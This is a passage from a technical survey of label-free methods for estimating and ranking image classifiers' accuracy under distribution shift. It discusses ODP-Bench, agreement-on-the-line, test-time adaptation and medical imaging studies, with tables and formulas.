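ODP-Bench also lists Waterbirds as a background shift, and only one proxy is effective on it. In its training data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can learn to classify the background. The target contains only waterbirds on land. Each picture's correct label is the same as it would have been in training, but the probability of "waterbird" given a land background has risen from low to 1. For a model that relies on the background, this amounts to concept shift. A proxy's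 effectiveness may therefore depend on whether the cues the model uses still predict the label, which varies with the model as well as the data.

### Why the worst subgroups defeat most proxies

The Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert targets are unusual because each contains only one class and consists of a group for which a learned cue is misleading. Having only one class is enough to explain the reversals of COT and COTT, which are the strongest.

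COT assumes that classes are as common in the target as in the source. Suppose a share $q$ of source pictures are waterbirds, the target contains nothing else, and a model that is always certain labels a share $a$ of them "waterbird". Its accuracy is $a$. If $a$ is larger than $q$, COT has to relabel the surplus as landbirds, at a cost of 1 per picture, so

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\mathrm{COT}}=a-q,\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\mathrm{COT}}=1-a+q$$

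Among models with $a$ above $q$, every extra correct prediction lowers the estimated accuracy, so the ranking is exactly reversed. With $q=0.25$, a model right on 40% of the pictures gets an estimate of 85%, and one right on 80% gets 45%. The measured rho for COT is −0.96 on Waterbirds, −0.92 on CelebA and −0.79 on CheXpert. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that targets like these may be unfair to COT and COTT.

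Yu and colleagues blame overconfidence for the other proxies' poor results. Most people with blond hair in CelebA's training data are women, so models learn the association and confidently classify blond men as not blond. A model that relies more on this association may be more confident and more often wrong, so confidence can rank less accurate models higher. Neighbourhood invariance has the same weakness.

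To separate the two explanations, Yu and colleagues ranked the models on one PACS category at a time. Each target again held a single class, but had no misleading cue tied to that class. They used the five proxies that do not need a mixture of classes: ATC, DoC, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo and agreement. In each of the seven categories, the five proxies' average rho was between 0.64 and 0.79, about the same as their average of 0.72 on all of PACS. On the worst-subgroup sets, they average 0.29 (Waterbirds), 0.28 (CelebA) and −0.50 (CheXpert).

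So for these five, a single-class target does not by itself cause the failure, and misleading cues are a more likely cause. The check did not include COT or COTT. PACS also differs from the subgroup sets in having seven classes instead of two and a change of style. A closer control would be an easy group from the same data, such as waterbirds on water.

The exact correlations on these three sets deserve little weight. The 30 models fall into six groups, and the models within each group differ only by random seed. If they perform alike, each correlation is close to one based on six items, and a random ordering of six items gives a rho above 0.7 about one time in fifteen. CelebA's target set also has only 180 photographs. The general failure and the reversal of COT and COTT on all three sets are more convincing than any single correlation, and the reversal has a clear mechanism.

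### The choice of models and of measure

A proxy's result on a dataset also depends on how the models were trained. On PACS, Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of pretraining: ordinary training on labels, MoCo, which learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. For ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT, the rank correlation was lowest with ordinary pretraining, higher with MoCo and highest with CLIP. Yu and colleagues suggest that models pretrained without class labels are less overconfident. For agreement, the correlation was highest with ordinary pretraining. Moving from ResNet-50 to the larger ViT-B/16 lowered most proxies' correlations, but not ATC's.

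They also retrained the PACS models with four methods designed to make networks cope better with new domains. The average rho over the ten proxies rose slightly, from 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.62. Some proxies changed much more. MaNo went from 0.49 to 0.79 with a method called RSC, and COTT went from 0.64 to 0.83 with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Both would change from ineffective to effective on the same test images. A difference of 0.2 or 0.3 in rho between two datasets with different model pools is therefore weak evidence about the shifts.

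Yu and colleagues preferred rho to R-squared, which can also understate a good ranking. On the product pictures in Office-Home, the dispersion score rises with accuracy along a curve, so its R-squared is only 0.475 even though its rho is 0.793.

Rho measures the whole ranking, but someone choosing a model cares mostly about the top of it. On ImageNet-A, where most models do badly, MaNo's overall rho was only 0.417 in this analysis and 0.209 in the main results. Yet nine of the 11 models it placed in the top tenth belonged there, and its rho within that group was 0.927. ATC showed the reverse on one NICO++ target, with a rho of 0.952 over all 30 models but 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest. Even on an "easy" dataset, a user may be unsure which of the best models to deploy.

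### What the errors show

The proxies look better on natural shifts in Garg and colleagues' MAE figures, which are in percentage points and after temperature scaling, than in ODP-Bench's correlations. The "natural" rows include ImageNet-V2, a similar reproduction of CIFAR-10 and, for the 200-class version of ImageNet, artistic renditions. The last four datasets come from BREEDS, which keeps some groups out of training.

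| Source | Target | Average confidence | DoC | Agreement | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Natural | 6.89 | 6.07 | 4.77 | 3.02 | 2.85 |
| | Corrupted | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet | Natural | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| | Corrupted | 8.51 | 7.90 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Natural | 8.61 | 7.81 | 5.13 | 2.04 | 1.45 |
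| | Corrupted | 13.35 | 12.38 | 5.41 | 3.09 | 2.68 |
| Entity-13 | Familiar groups | 10.88 | 10.47 | 10.71 | 3.88 | 4.19 |
| | New groups | 21.64 | 21.22 | 20.61 | 10.28 | 6.63 |
| Entity-30 | Familiar groups | 14.30 | 13.46 | 12.92 | 7.75 | 7.64 |
| | New groups | 26.27 | 25.42 | 23.16 | 14.30 | 10.57 |
| Living-17 | Familiar groups | 10.46 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| | New groups | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 14.49 | 11.39 |
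| Nonliving-26 | Familiar groups | 16.14 | 15.58 | 16.63 | 10.24 | 10.26 |
| | New groups | 29.87 | 29.31 | 29.56 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

In the first three datasets, every proxy has a smaller error on the natural sets than on the corrupted ones. This is partly because severe corruption lowers a model's accuracy more, which leaves more room for error in a proxy's estimate.

These results are compatible with the lower correlations in ODP-Bench if accuracies on the natural sets span a narrower range. ATC's rho is 0.95 on CIFAR-10-C and only 0.72 on CIFAR-10.1, but its error is also lower on CIFAR-10.1, at 2.85 points compared with 3.87.

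New groups raise the error of every proxy on all four BREEDS datasets, not only on Living-17.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) retested most of the same proxies on models saved at different stages of training, and its results partly agree. On ImageNet, entropy-based ATC again had smaller errors on natural shifts (1.48 points) than on corruptions (4.07). On CIFAR-10, COT and COTT did slightly worse on natural shifts than on corruptions, and ATC's errors were above 12 points on both, several times those that Garg and colleagues found. The size of the errors evidently depends a great deal on the models tested.

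The same work introduces FRAP, which brings in a second model from outside. FRAP rescales the outside model's probabilities to match the tested model's on the target images, then averages the two, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It scores each image by how well the tested model agrees with this average and applies a threshold set on source data, as ATC does. Averaged over the four BREEDS datasets, the errors are:

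| Method | Familiar groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, entropy | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| COTT | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 6.5 | 8.2 |

With CLIP as the outside model, new groups are no longer harder. This makes sense if CLIP's training images included the animals and objects missing from the tested model's. But SigLIP, another model trained on images and text, does not bring this benefit, and FRAP with CLIP has the largest error of the four on familiar groups. Outside knowledge may not explain all of FRAP's performance. FRAP's average error over all the datasets was 8.10 points with random probabilities in place of the outside model's, compared with 6.53 with CLIP and about 8.5 for ATC.

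### Which natural shifts are hard

Judged by both correlation and error, repeated data collection is among the easiest shifts for the proxies. The best ones rank models well on ImageNet-V2 and estimate accuracy there to within a few points. New backgrounds are also easy if the background did not predict the class in training. Style changes are moderately difficult. ATC and COTT reach at least 0.84 on Office-Home and DomainNet but are weaker on PACS, and Yu and colleagues observe that fewer proxies work as the number of styles grows.

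Accuracy is hard to estimate when the classes contain new groups, and rankings are hard to predict when a learned cue misleads the model on some groups. In both cases, the model misclassifies some images without becoming less confident, which seldom happens with noise and blur.

Some difficult sets don't fit this account as well. Only agreement works on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. ATC fails on ImageNet's video frames, with a rho of −0.10, though COT and COTT succeed. Results for new hospitals, regions and dates range from nearly perfect to reversed.

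### What newer proxies are tested on

Researchers who introduced proxies in 2026 relied less on corruptions than earlier researchers did, but few tested their proxies on the shifts that caused the worst failures in ODP-Bench. Some of the new methods need no target data, so they can rank models by expected robustness before anyone knows where the models will be deployed.

*STAMP* is one of these. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare how much a model's output differs between two source images of the same class and between two of different classes:

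$$\mathrm{STAMP}=1-\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{different}}}$$

$D$ is the average squared distance between the two probability vectors. Over 27 ImageNet models, the score's rho with accuracy was 0.984 on ObjectNet, 0.928 on ImageNet-A and 0.905 on the corruptions in ImageNet-C, its lowest value on five image benchmarks. After controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlation was 0.949 on ObjectNet and 0.662 on ImageNet-C. Because the score does not use target data, it ranks the models the same way on every benchmark, and the differences between benchmarks reflect only how much each shift changes the models' order by accuracy.

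*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal pathways a network uses for each class in different domains. Its score reached a rho of 0.88 over 48 models on PACS, against 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between two sets of activations. All three of its benchmarks test changes of style. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) instead has its main results on CIFAR, with supporting results on ImageNet-C, a text task and a citation network. Some of the supporting studies compare only a few models, a limitation stated in the paper.

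In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) aim both to choose a model before deployment and to monitor it afterwards. For the first task, they use one collection each for shifts in style, hospital and camera location.

| Work | Corruptions | Other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-C | Reproduced datasets, satellite images, new groups |
| *TopoGeoScore* | ImageNet-C | Text and citation data |
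| Mahbub and Biswas | ImageNet-C | Viewpoint, household location, style, misclassified photographs, hospitals |
| Banerjee and colleagues | None | Style |
| Peng and colleagues, choosing a model | None | Style, hospital, camera location |
| Larrea and colleagues | None | Hospitals |

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) mainly studies misleading cues. It ranks 21 models that answer yes-or-no questions about photographs, using test sets in which 80% of the questions are misleading. It also reports selection regret, which ODP-Bench does not. On new images from two of its three photograph collections, choosing a model by the proposed score instead of by source error reduced the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. Correcting for the true balance of yes and no answers did worse on all three collections, so a change in class frequencies does not explain the gain. On the third collection, COCO,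 the proposed score did no better than source error, and average confidence did better than both. On COCO's main test sets, average confidence had a regret of 0.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the proposed score.

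## New hospitals, new places and later dates

People who deploy a classifier usually move it to a new site or keep using it for years. WILDS, a public collection of datasets with natural shifts, comes closer to these situations than sketches or video frames do, because its target data come from other hospitals, cameras, regions, years or laboratory runs. Yu and colleagues included four of its image datasets in ODP-Bench and trained 90 models on each, covering 30 architectures. ODP-Bench also includes two other relevant datasets, TerraInc (photographs from automatic wildlife cameras) and ImageNet-Vid (video frames). The table gives the rank correlation between each proxy and true accuracy.

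| Dataset | What changes | ATC | DoC | Nuclear norm | Dispersion score | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.63 | 0.75 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
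| TerraInc | Camera location | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batch | 0.98 | −0.74 | 0.88 | 0.86 | −0.54 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Video frame | −0.10 | −0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

No proxy works on all six datasets. COTT comes closest, with correlations of at least 0.62 on every dataset except TerraInc. MaNo, which is not in the table, has correlations between −0.36 and 0.06 on the first five.

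MaNo's figure for RxRx1, a set of cell images, is −0.36. Xie and colleagues reported an R-squared of 0.977 on the same collection, apparently from three test sets per architecture. That result is therefore little help in choosing between models for a new batch of cells.

### A new hospital

Camelyon17 consists of small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph-node tissue. The classifier decides whether a patch contains tumour. The target is 85,054 patches from a hospital that is not in the training set and stains its slides differently.

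ATC has a rank correlation of only 0.30, and agreement ranks the models largely in reverse, at −0.64. COT reaches 0.80. ATC and agreement probably rank the models poorly because both start from a model's source accuracy, which on this dataset is a weak predictor of its accuracy at the new hospital.

COT uses the class frequencies instead. It assumes they are the same in source and target, which holds in WILDS because the patches are sampled so that about half show tumour in both. If a new stain causes a model to label 80% of patches as tumour, at least 30% of its predictions must be wrong, whatever their confidence, and COT counts these errors. A real hospital would not balance its patches like this, and tumour could be much rarer there than in the training data. COT's 0.80 is therefore probably better than a pathology department should expect.

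The result also comes from a single target hospital. Another hospital's stain might cause errors in different models, which might change how the proxies rank.

Roschewitz and Glocker tested their distance check, which counts images far from the training data as errors, on 13 tasks. These include iWildCam, FMoW, RxRx1, Camelyon17 and a second set of tissue images from different sites. The version with a separate distance limit for each class reduced ATC's MAE by a median of 30% over the 13 tasks. That median also covers corrupted images and sketches, so it is not an estimate of the gain at a new hospital.

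### New places

FMoW contains satellite images in 62 classes of building and land use. ATC and COTT rank the FMoW models almost perfectly, and agreement and the nuclear norm also pass Yu and colleagues' threshold of 0.7.

No proxy passes that threshold on either set of wildlife photographs. The highest correlation is 0.67 on iWildCam and 0.44 on TerraInc. iWildCam has 182 classes and 42,791 target images from cameras in new locations. TerraInc has ten classes and four locations, and each of its correlations is an average over four experiments, each with a different location held out.

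Wildlife cameras plausibly combine several difficulties that corruptions leave out. Each camera stays in one spot, so its pictures share nearly the same background and a particular mix of species. A model can learn that a certain clearing usually means deer, which is no help at a new camera. The class frequencies also change, which would explain why COT and COTT fall slightly below zero on TerraInc. On NICO++, where backgrounds also change, nine of the ten proxies worked. Proxies evidently work much better under a change of background when the species don't change too.

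### Later dates

FMoW's target images come from later years than its training images, but the mix of world regions also changes. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of time from the effect of place.

ImageNet-Vid consists of neighbouring video frames taken only moments apart, so it tests whether a model copes with small movements and motion blur. The frames contain nothing comparable to a new scanner or a new strain of a disease. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the 22,179 images amount to far fewer independent tests.

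RxRx1 may be the closest of the six to a later date at the same place. Biologists repeat an experiment in batches, with slight unintended differences between runs. The classifier has to recognise which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. ATC, agreement and COTT all reach 0.98 here. But the biologists try to keep conditions constant between runs, while a hospital's patients and equipment change without such control.

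All these results also come from ranking many models on one target set, so they don't show whether a single model's proxy would fall along with its accuracy from month to month.

### How agreement-on-the-line works

Plotting each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy makes the difference between FMoW and Camelyon17 clearer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* does this for at least 150 neural networks on each WILDS dataset discussed below. The points for FMoW lie almost exactly on a line, with an R-squared of 0.998. The R-squared is 0.738 for iWildCam and only 0.263 for Camelyon17.

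Before fitting the line, one converts the accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Differences near 100% become larger, and the relation becomes straighter:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_S)+b$$

The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ cannot come from target accuracies, since those are unknown. The simpler of the paper's two estimators, ALine-S, takes them from agreement rates:

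1. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on source images and how often they agree on target images.
2. Convert both rates with the probit function and fit a line through the pairs.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source images and use the fitted line to convert it into a target accuracy.

On FMoW, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. A model with 60% source accuracy has a probit value of 0.253, which the line converts to 0.121, an estimated target accuracy of 54.8%. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163, gives 53.1%, so the estimate is 1.7 points too high.

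ALine-S gives two models with the same source accuracy the same estimate, even if one of them disagrees with all the others on the target. The second estimator, ALine-D, uses that information. For models $h$ and $h'$, with $z$ for a probit accuracy and $g$ for a probit agreement rate, it assumes

$$\frac{z_T(h)+z_T(h')}{2}=g_T(h,h')+a\left(\frac{z_S(h)+z_S(h')}{2}-g_S(h,h')\right)$$

Computing the right-hand side requires no target labels. Each pair of models gives one equation for the average of two unknown accuracies, and with three or more models the equations determine every accuracy. Suppose the averages are 0.6 for models A and B, 0.5 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. Then A must be 0.8, B 0.4 and C 0.2, which correspond to accuracies of 79%, 66% and 58%. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the best fit.

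If the agreement rates do not lie near a line, the user has reason to distrust the estimates. The table compares this check with the errors, given as mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points.

| Target | R-squared, accuracy | R-squared, agreement | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 |
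| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.94 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |

The check would have flagged both iWildCam and Camelyon17 before anyone labelled a target image. ATC gives no such warning, and its errors on both datasets are about 12 points. ALine-D still has the lowest error of the three methods on Camelyon17, but average confidence does slightly better than ALine-D on iWildCam. Each figure for average confidence and ATC is the better of the results with and without temperature scaling, and a real user could not tell which was better without target labels.

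The two failures have different causes. On Camelyon17, the agreement line is close to the accuracy line. For a model with 95% source accuracy, they give target accuracies of 76% and 75%. The errors arise because individual models lie far from both lines. On iWildCam, the agreement line itself is wrong. For a model with 70% source accuracy, it gives a target accuracy of 55%, while the accuracy line gives 63%.

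On FMoW, source accuracy predicts target accuracy almost perfectly, so anyone can rank the models by source accuracy without a proxy. ATC's rank correlation of 0.96 there may largely reflect the source accuracy it uses to set its threshold. Yu and colleagues' version of DoC leaves out source accuracy and reaches only 0.17. ODP-Bench doesn't include ranking by source accuracy among its ten proxies, so its results don't show how much the proxies add to that ranking.

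The check, like the proxies, cannot detect a change in labelling practice. The two lines also appear to match only for neural networks. Their slopes differ for random forests and several other kinds of classifier.

A developer can meet the need for many models by saving copies of one network during training and treating them as separate models. With copies of a single ResNet, ALine-D's MAE was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

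### Repairing the line by adapting the model

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the target data without labels. A simple version recomputes the averages and variances in the normalisation layers from target images. Other versions, such as TENT and ETA, also tune those layers to make the network's predictions more certain. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that adaptation also moves accuracies back towards a line. On Camelyon17, TENT raised the R-squared from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

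Some corruptions break the line too. For CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, both R-squared values were below 0.4 before adaptation and close to 1 after it. Fog and snow preserve the line, even though they belong to the same corrupted benchmark as the noise. So whether a shift is natural or synthetic does not determine whether this method works.

A simplified model explains why noise has this effect. Suppose two classes have normally distributed features with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy

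$$\mathrm{Acc}=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)$$

A shift that multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and all standard deviations by $\gamma$ multiplies the fraction by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$ in probit units.

For example, two classifiers might each use one feature. The first feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both classifiers are 84% accurate. If a shift halves both means, both fall to 69%. If it adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature, the first classifier falls to 81% and the second to 67%. The noise is large relative to the second feature but small relative to the first, so the classifiers' accuracies differ widely after the shift even though they were equal on the source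 data.

Kim and colleagues measured whether adaptation removes this kind of distortion inside real networks. On the noisy CIFAR-10 images, they compared the directions of the class means in source and target features. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match, rose from 0.69 to 0.99 after they recomputed the normalisation statistics. For the covariances, it rose from 0.75 to 0.97. The remaining shift was mostly a change of scale, and the formula's predicted slope (0.751) was close to the measured slope (0.758). They present this as a strong clue rather than a full explanation, because the formula covers only linear classifiers and normally distributed data.

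The practical effect on the estimates depends on the dataset. The first column of figures gives the percentage of images the models misclassify, and the others give the MAE of the accuracy estimates in points.

| Target | Adaptation | Misclassified | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | None | 34.07 | 13.46 | 14.91 | 21.69 |
| | TENT | 14.37 | 2.27 | 3.00 | 6.94 |
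| | ETA | 16.43 | 1.42 | 3.05 | 6.85 |
| iWildCam | None | 50.27 | 2.82 | 7.12 | 23.86 |
| | TENT | 47.39 | 2.96 | 5.44 | 28.03 |
| | ETA | 46.49 | 2.82 | 6.61 | 29.34 |

On Camelyon17, adaptation more than halves the misclassification rate and makes every estimate much more accurate. On iWildCam, it improves the classifiers only a little, and ALine-D's error, already below 3 points, hardly changes. Average confidence becomes a less accurate estimate there, probably because TENT and ETA make both correct and incorrect predictions more confident.

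The errors before adaptation differ a good deal from those in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. On Camelyon17, ALine-D was off by 5.47 points in the earlier experiments and by 13.46 points in these. On iWildCam, its error was higher in the earlier experiments. The two sets of experiments used different pools of models, so an error measured on one pool is only a rough guide to the error on another.

Kim and colleagues also used the repaired line to choose between models. If accuracies lie on a rising line, the model with the best source accuracy should also be best on the target. On Camelyon17, they varied the architecture, learning rate, batch size and number of adaptation steps in turn, and each time picked the version with the highest source accuracy. Its target accuracy was at most 1.4 points below that of the best version. With MixVal, an existing label-free method, this gap reached 28.9 points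 when the architecture was varied.

However, the estimates apply to the adapted model, so a hospital that must use a fixed, approved version of a classifier learns nothing about that version from them. The repair also works best for networks with batch normalisation. When Kim and colleagues adapted only the last layer of networks without batch normalisation, the R-squared on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement.

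### Six chest X-ray models

The chest X-ray study by Larrea and colleagues is closer to the choice a hospital actually faces, since it compares public models that a hospital could download. Its source collections are MIMIC-CXR (37,457 images), a subset of NIH ChestX-ray14 (4,770) and a subset of CheXpert (563). The target is PadChest (88,018).

They tested each of the six models in two ways. They first trained a small classification layer on source labels. For the zero-shot test, they trained nothing and compared each X-ray with written descriptions of pneumonia and of its absence. The true ranking is by AUC on the target, the probability that a model scores a random pneumonia case higher than a random case without pneumonia. The table shows how well the proxy and the AUC on held-out source images each correlate with that ranking.

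| Source | Use of the models | Proxy | Source AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Trained layer | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| NIH | Trained layer | 0.943 | 0.829 |
| CheXpert | Trained layer | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Zero-shot | 0.714 to 0.886 | 0.943 |
| NIH | Zero-shot | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| CheXpert | Zero-shot | 0.943 | 0.886 |

Source AUC does better in three of the six settings, the proxy in two, and they tie in one. The range in the fourth row comes from dividing the X-rays into 5, 10 or 20 bins.

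Only six of the 720 possible orders of six models have at most one swapped pair of neighbours, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the correlation of 0.943. But the result leaves wide uncertainty about how the proxy would rank other models. An approximate 95% interval, using Fisher's transformation, is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.943)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{6-3}}\right)$$

which runs from 0.56 to 0.99. The approximation is rough for so few models. Having three sources narrows the interval less than it might seem, because the six models and the target hospital are the same each time.

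The ranking is also easier at the bottom than in the middle. The general-purpose version of CLIP, one of the six models, has no special training on X-rays, and with a trained layer the proxy correctly ranks it last for all three sources. The swapped pairs are in the middle of the order and have similar AUCs, so the proxy's first choice was the best model in each of these three cases, and selection regret was zero. For a hospital that wants one good model, a correct first choice matters more than the exact correlation.

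When the large MIMIC-CXR collection was the source, the proxy beat source AUC only after Larrea and colleagues cut the held-out images to 50. The mean correlation was then 0.683 for the proxy and 0.605 for source AUC, both low enough that a hospital in this position would still often get the order wrong.

### Simulated and real scanner changes

In the MOVAL experiments, Li and colleagues measured estimation errors under both kinds of test for the same medical tasks, so the results can be compared directly. Three of the tasks are segmentation, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to an organ or lesion. The usual measure is the Dice score, the overlap between the marked area and the correct one, from 0 to 100%.

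For each segmentation task, Li and colleagues trained a network on scans from one source, then tested the estimates on real scans from other scanners or institutions and on up to 83 simulated shifts, which change the geometry, appearance or noise of the scans. They tested skin-lesion classification on seven outside collections, without simulated shifts. MOVAL's ensemble averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimation methods. Errors are in points of Dice score for segmentation and points of accuracy for skin lesions.

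| Task | Test conditions | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 65 simulated | 17.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| | 4 real | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate | 83 simulated | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| | 5 real | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions | 83 simulated | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| | 12 real | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |
| Skin lesions | 7 real | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |

For the heart and prostate, MOVAL's error under simulated shifts roughly predicted its error on real scans. For brain lesions, the error on real scans was 12 times as large as under simulated shifts. The simulated results did not show which task would have this problem, since MOVAL's error in them was lower for brain lesions than for the heart.

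One reason may be that the simulated scans are altered versions of the validation scans. They show the same patients and lesions, and MOVAL had already used the originals for calibration. The 12 real test sets contain 565 other cases. Stroke lesions vary greatly in size, shape and position, while prostates look much alike, so a change of patients probably matters more for stroke lesions. Simulating a scanner change leaves out the change of patients that comes with a new site.

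The summary results also understate the scale of the failure. Li and colleagues report an average Dice error of 7.74 points for MOVAL on the two three-dimensional tasks, prostate and brain lesions. That average weights the simulated and real conditions equally. Three of its four components are between 1.6 and 2.1 points. The fourth is 25.5 points, and it is the relevant figure for a hospital planning to segment brain lesions on a new scanner.

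### Ranking segmentation models

Biologists and radiologists can often download several segmentation models for one task and need to know which suits their images. Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, rank such models by how steady their output is. They run a model on an image, then run it again after adding noise to the image or randomly switching off some of the network's internal features. In one version, the score is the overlap between the two outputs:

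$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pixels that the model marks before and after the disturbance. The idea is the same as in neighbourhood invariance. The score excludes pixels that the model marks in neither output, because the background would otherwise dominate. The noise is part of the proxy, while the shift under test is a real change of dataset.

Talks and colleagues ranked 15 models that find mitochondria in electron microscope images and seven that find cell nuclei in light microscope images, using four target datasets for each task. The mean rank correlation between the score and true performance was 0.83 to 0.86 for mitochondria and 0.77 to 0.85 for nuclei, depending on the version of the score. The nuclear norm's mean correlation was only 0.20 for mitochondria and 0.17 for nuclei, and the dispersion score's was slightly negative for both. When they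 turned one mitochondria dataset into a classification task, asking only whether an image contained any mitochondria, proxies designed for classification worked well. A proxy's success on classification therefore doesn't carry over to segmentation, even on images from the same microscope.

They also ranked eight models on three-dimensional jaw scans from a public competition, ToothFairy2. The test scans came from a different institution than the training scans. Over all 42 classes, the versions of their score had rank correlations between 0.83 and 1.00, compared with 0.28 for the nuclear norm and 0.50 for the dispersion score. As with the chest X-rays, these values are very uncertain because they come from few models and one target institution.

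The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Talks and colleagues adapted 12 mitochondria models to new data with Mean Teacher, which trains a network to give consistent predictions on unlabelled target images. After adaptation, the rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.91 on three target datasets but 0.24 on the fourth, VNC. Several models had learned to mark other structures that look like mitochondria, and the adaptation reinforced this error, so their predictions were stable but wrong. With an adaptation method that only updates the normalisation statistics, the correlation on VNC was 0.47. Adaptation can therefore make one proxy more reliable, as it did for ALine-D on Camelyon17, but weaken another that measures the property the adaptation trains for.

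## Whether better-chosen corruptions can stand in for natural shifts

The simulated shifts in the MOVAL experiments did not reveal MOVAL's large errors on real scans of brain lesions. A better selection of corruptions might have revealed them, or altering existing images may never reproduce what changes at a new hospital. Some evidence supports each view. Selecting corruptions better helps a little, and image generators that imitate one specific change can help more, but some changes still can't be reproduced.

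Most of this research measures robustness, meaning how well a model's accuracy holds up under a shift. It does not test label-free proxies, so it bears on them only indirectly.

### From model robustness to proxies

If the models that do best on corrupted images often do worse than others at a new hospital, a proxy that ranks models accurately on corrupted images has been validated against a different ranking from the hospital's. It could still rank them accurately at the hospital, because users recompute most proxies on each target dataset. But it could also fail there even if the two rankings matched, since a model's confidence could correlate with its accuracy on noisy images but not on the hospital's images.

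The link is tighter for a score that uses only source data, such as STAMP, because it ranks the models the same way everywhere. Suppose the score has a correlation $a$ with accuracy on corrupted images, and that accuracy has a correlation $b$ with accuracy under a natural shift. The score's correlation $c$ with accuracy under the natural shift must then satisfy

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\ \le\ c\ \le\ ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

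With $a=0.95$, $c$ lies between 0.51 and 0.92 if $b$ is 0.75, and between 0.14 and 0.70 if $b$ is 0.44. Published estimates of $b$ range from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to do better on every kind of image, which by itself makes accuracy on corrupted images correlate with accuracy under natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, removed this effect. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and defined a model's effective robustness as its target accuracy beyond what its source accuracy predicts:

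$$E(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_T(f)-\beta(\mathrm{Acc}_S(f))$$

The function $\beta$ comes from a straight line fitted to 78 ordinary models, after converting each accuracy $x$ to $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$. For example, one of the most accurate models scores 88.3% on ImageNet. The line predicts a loss of 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, but the model loses only 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

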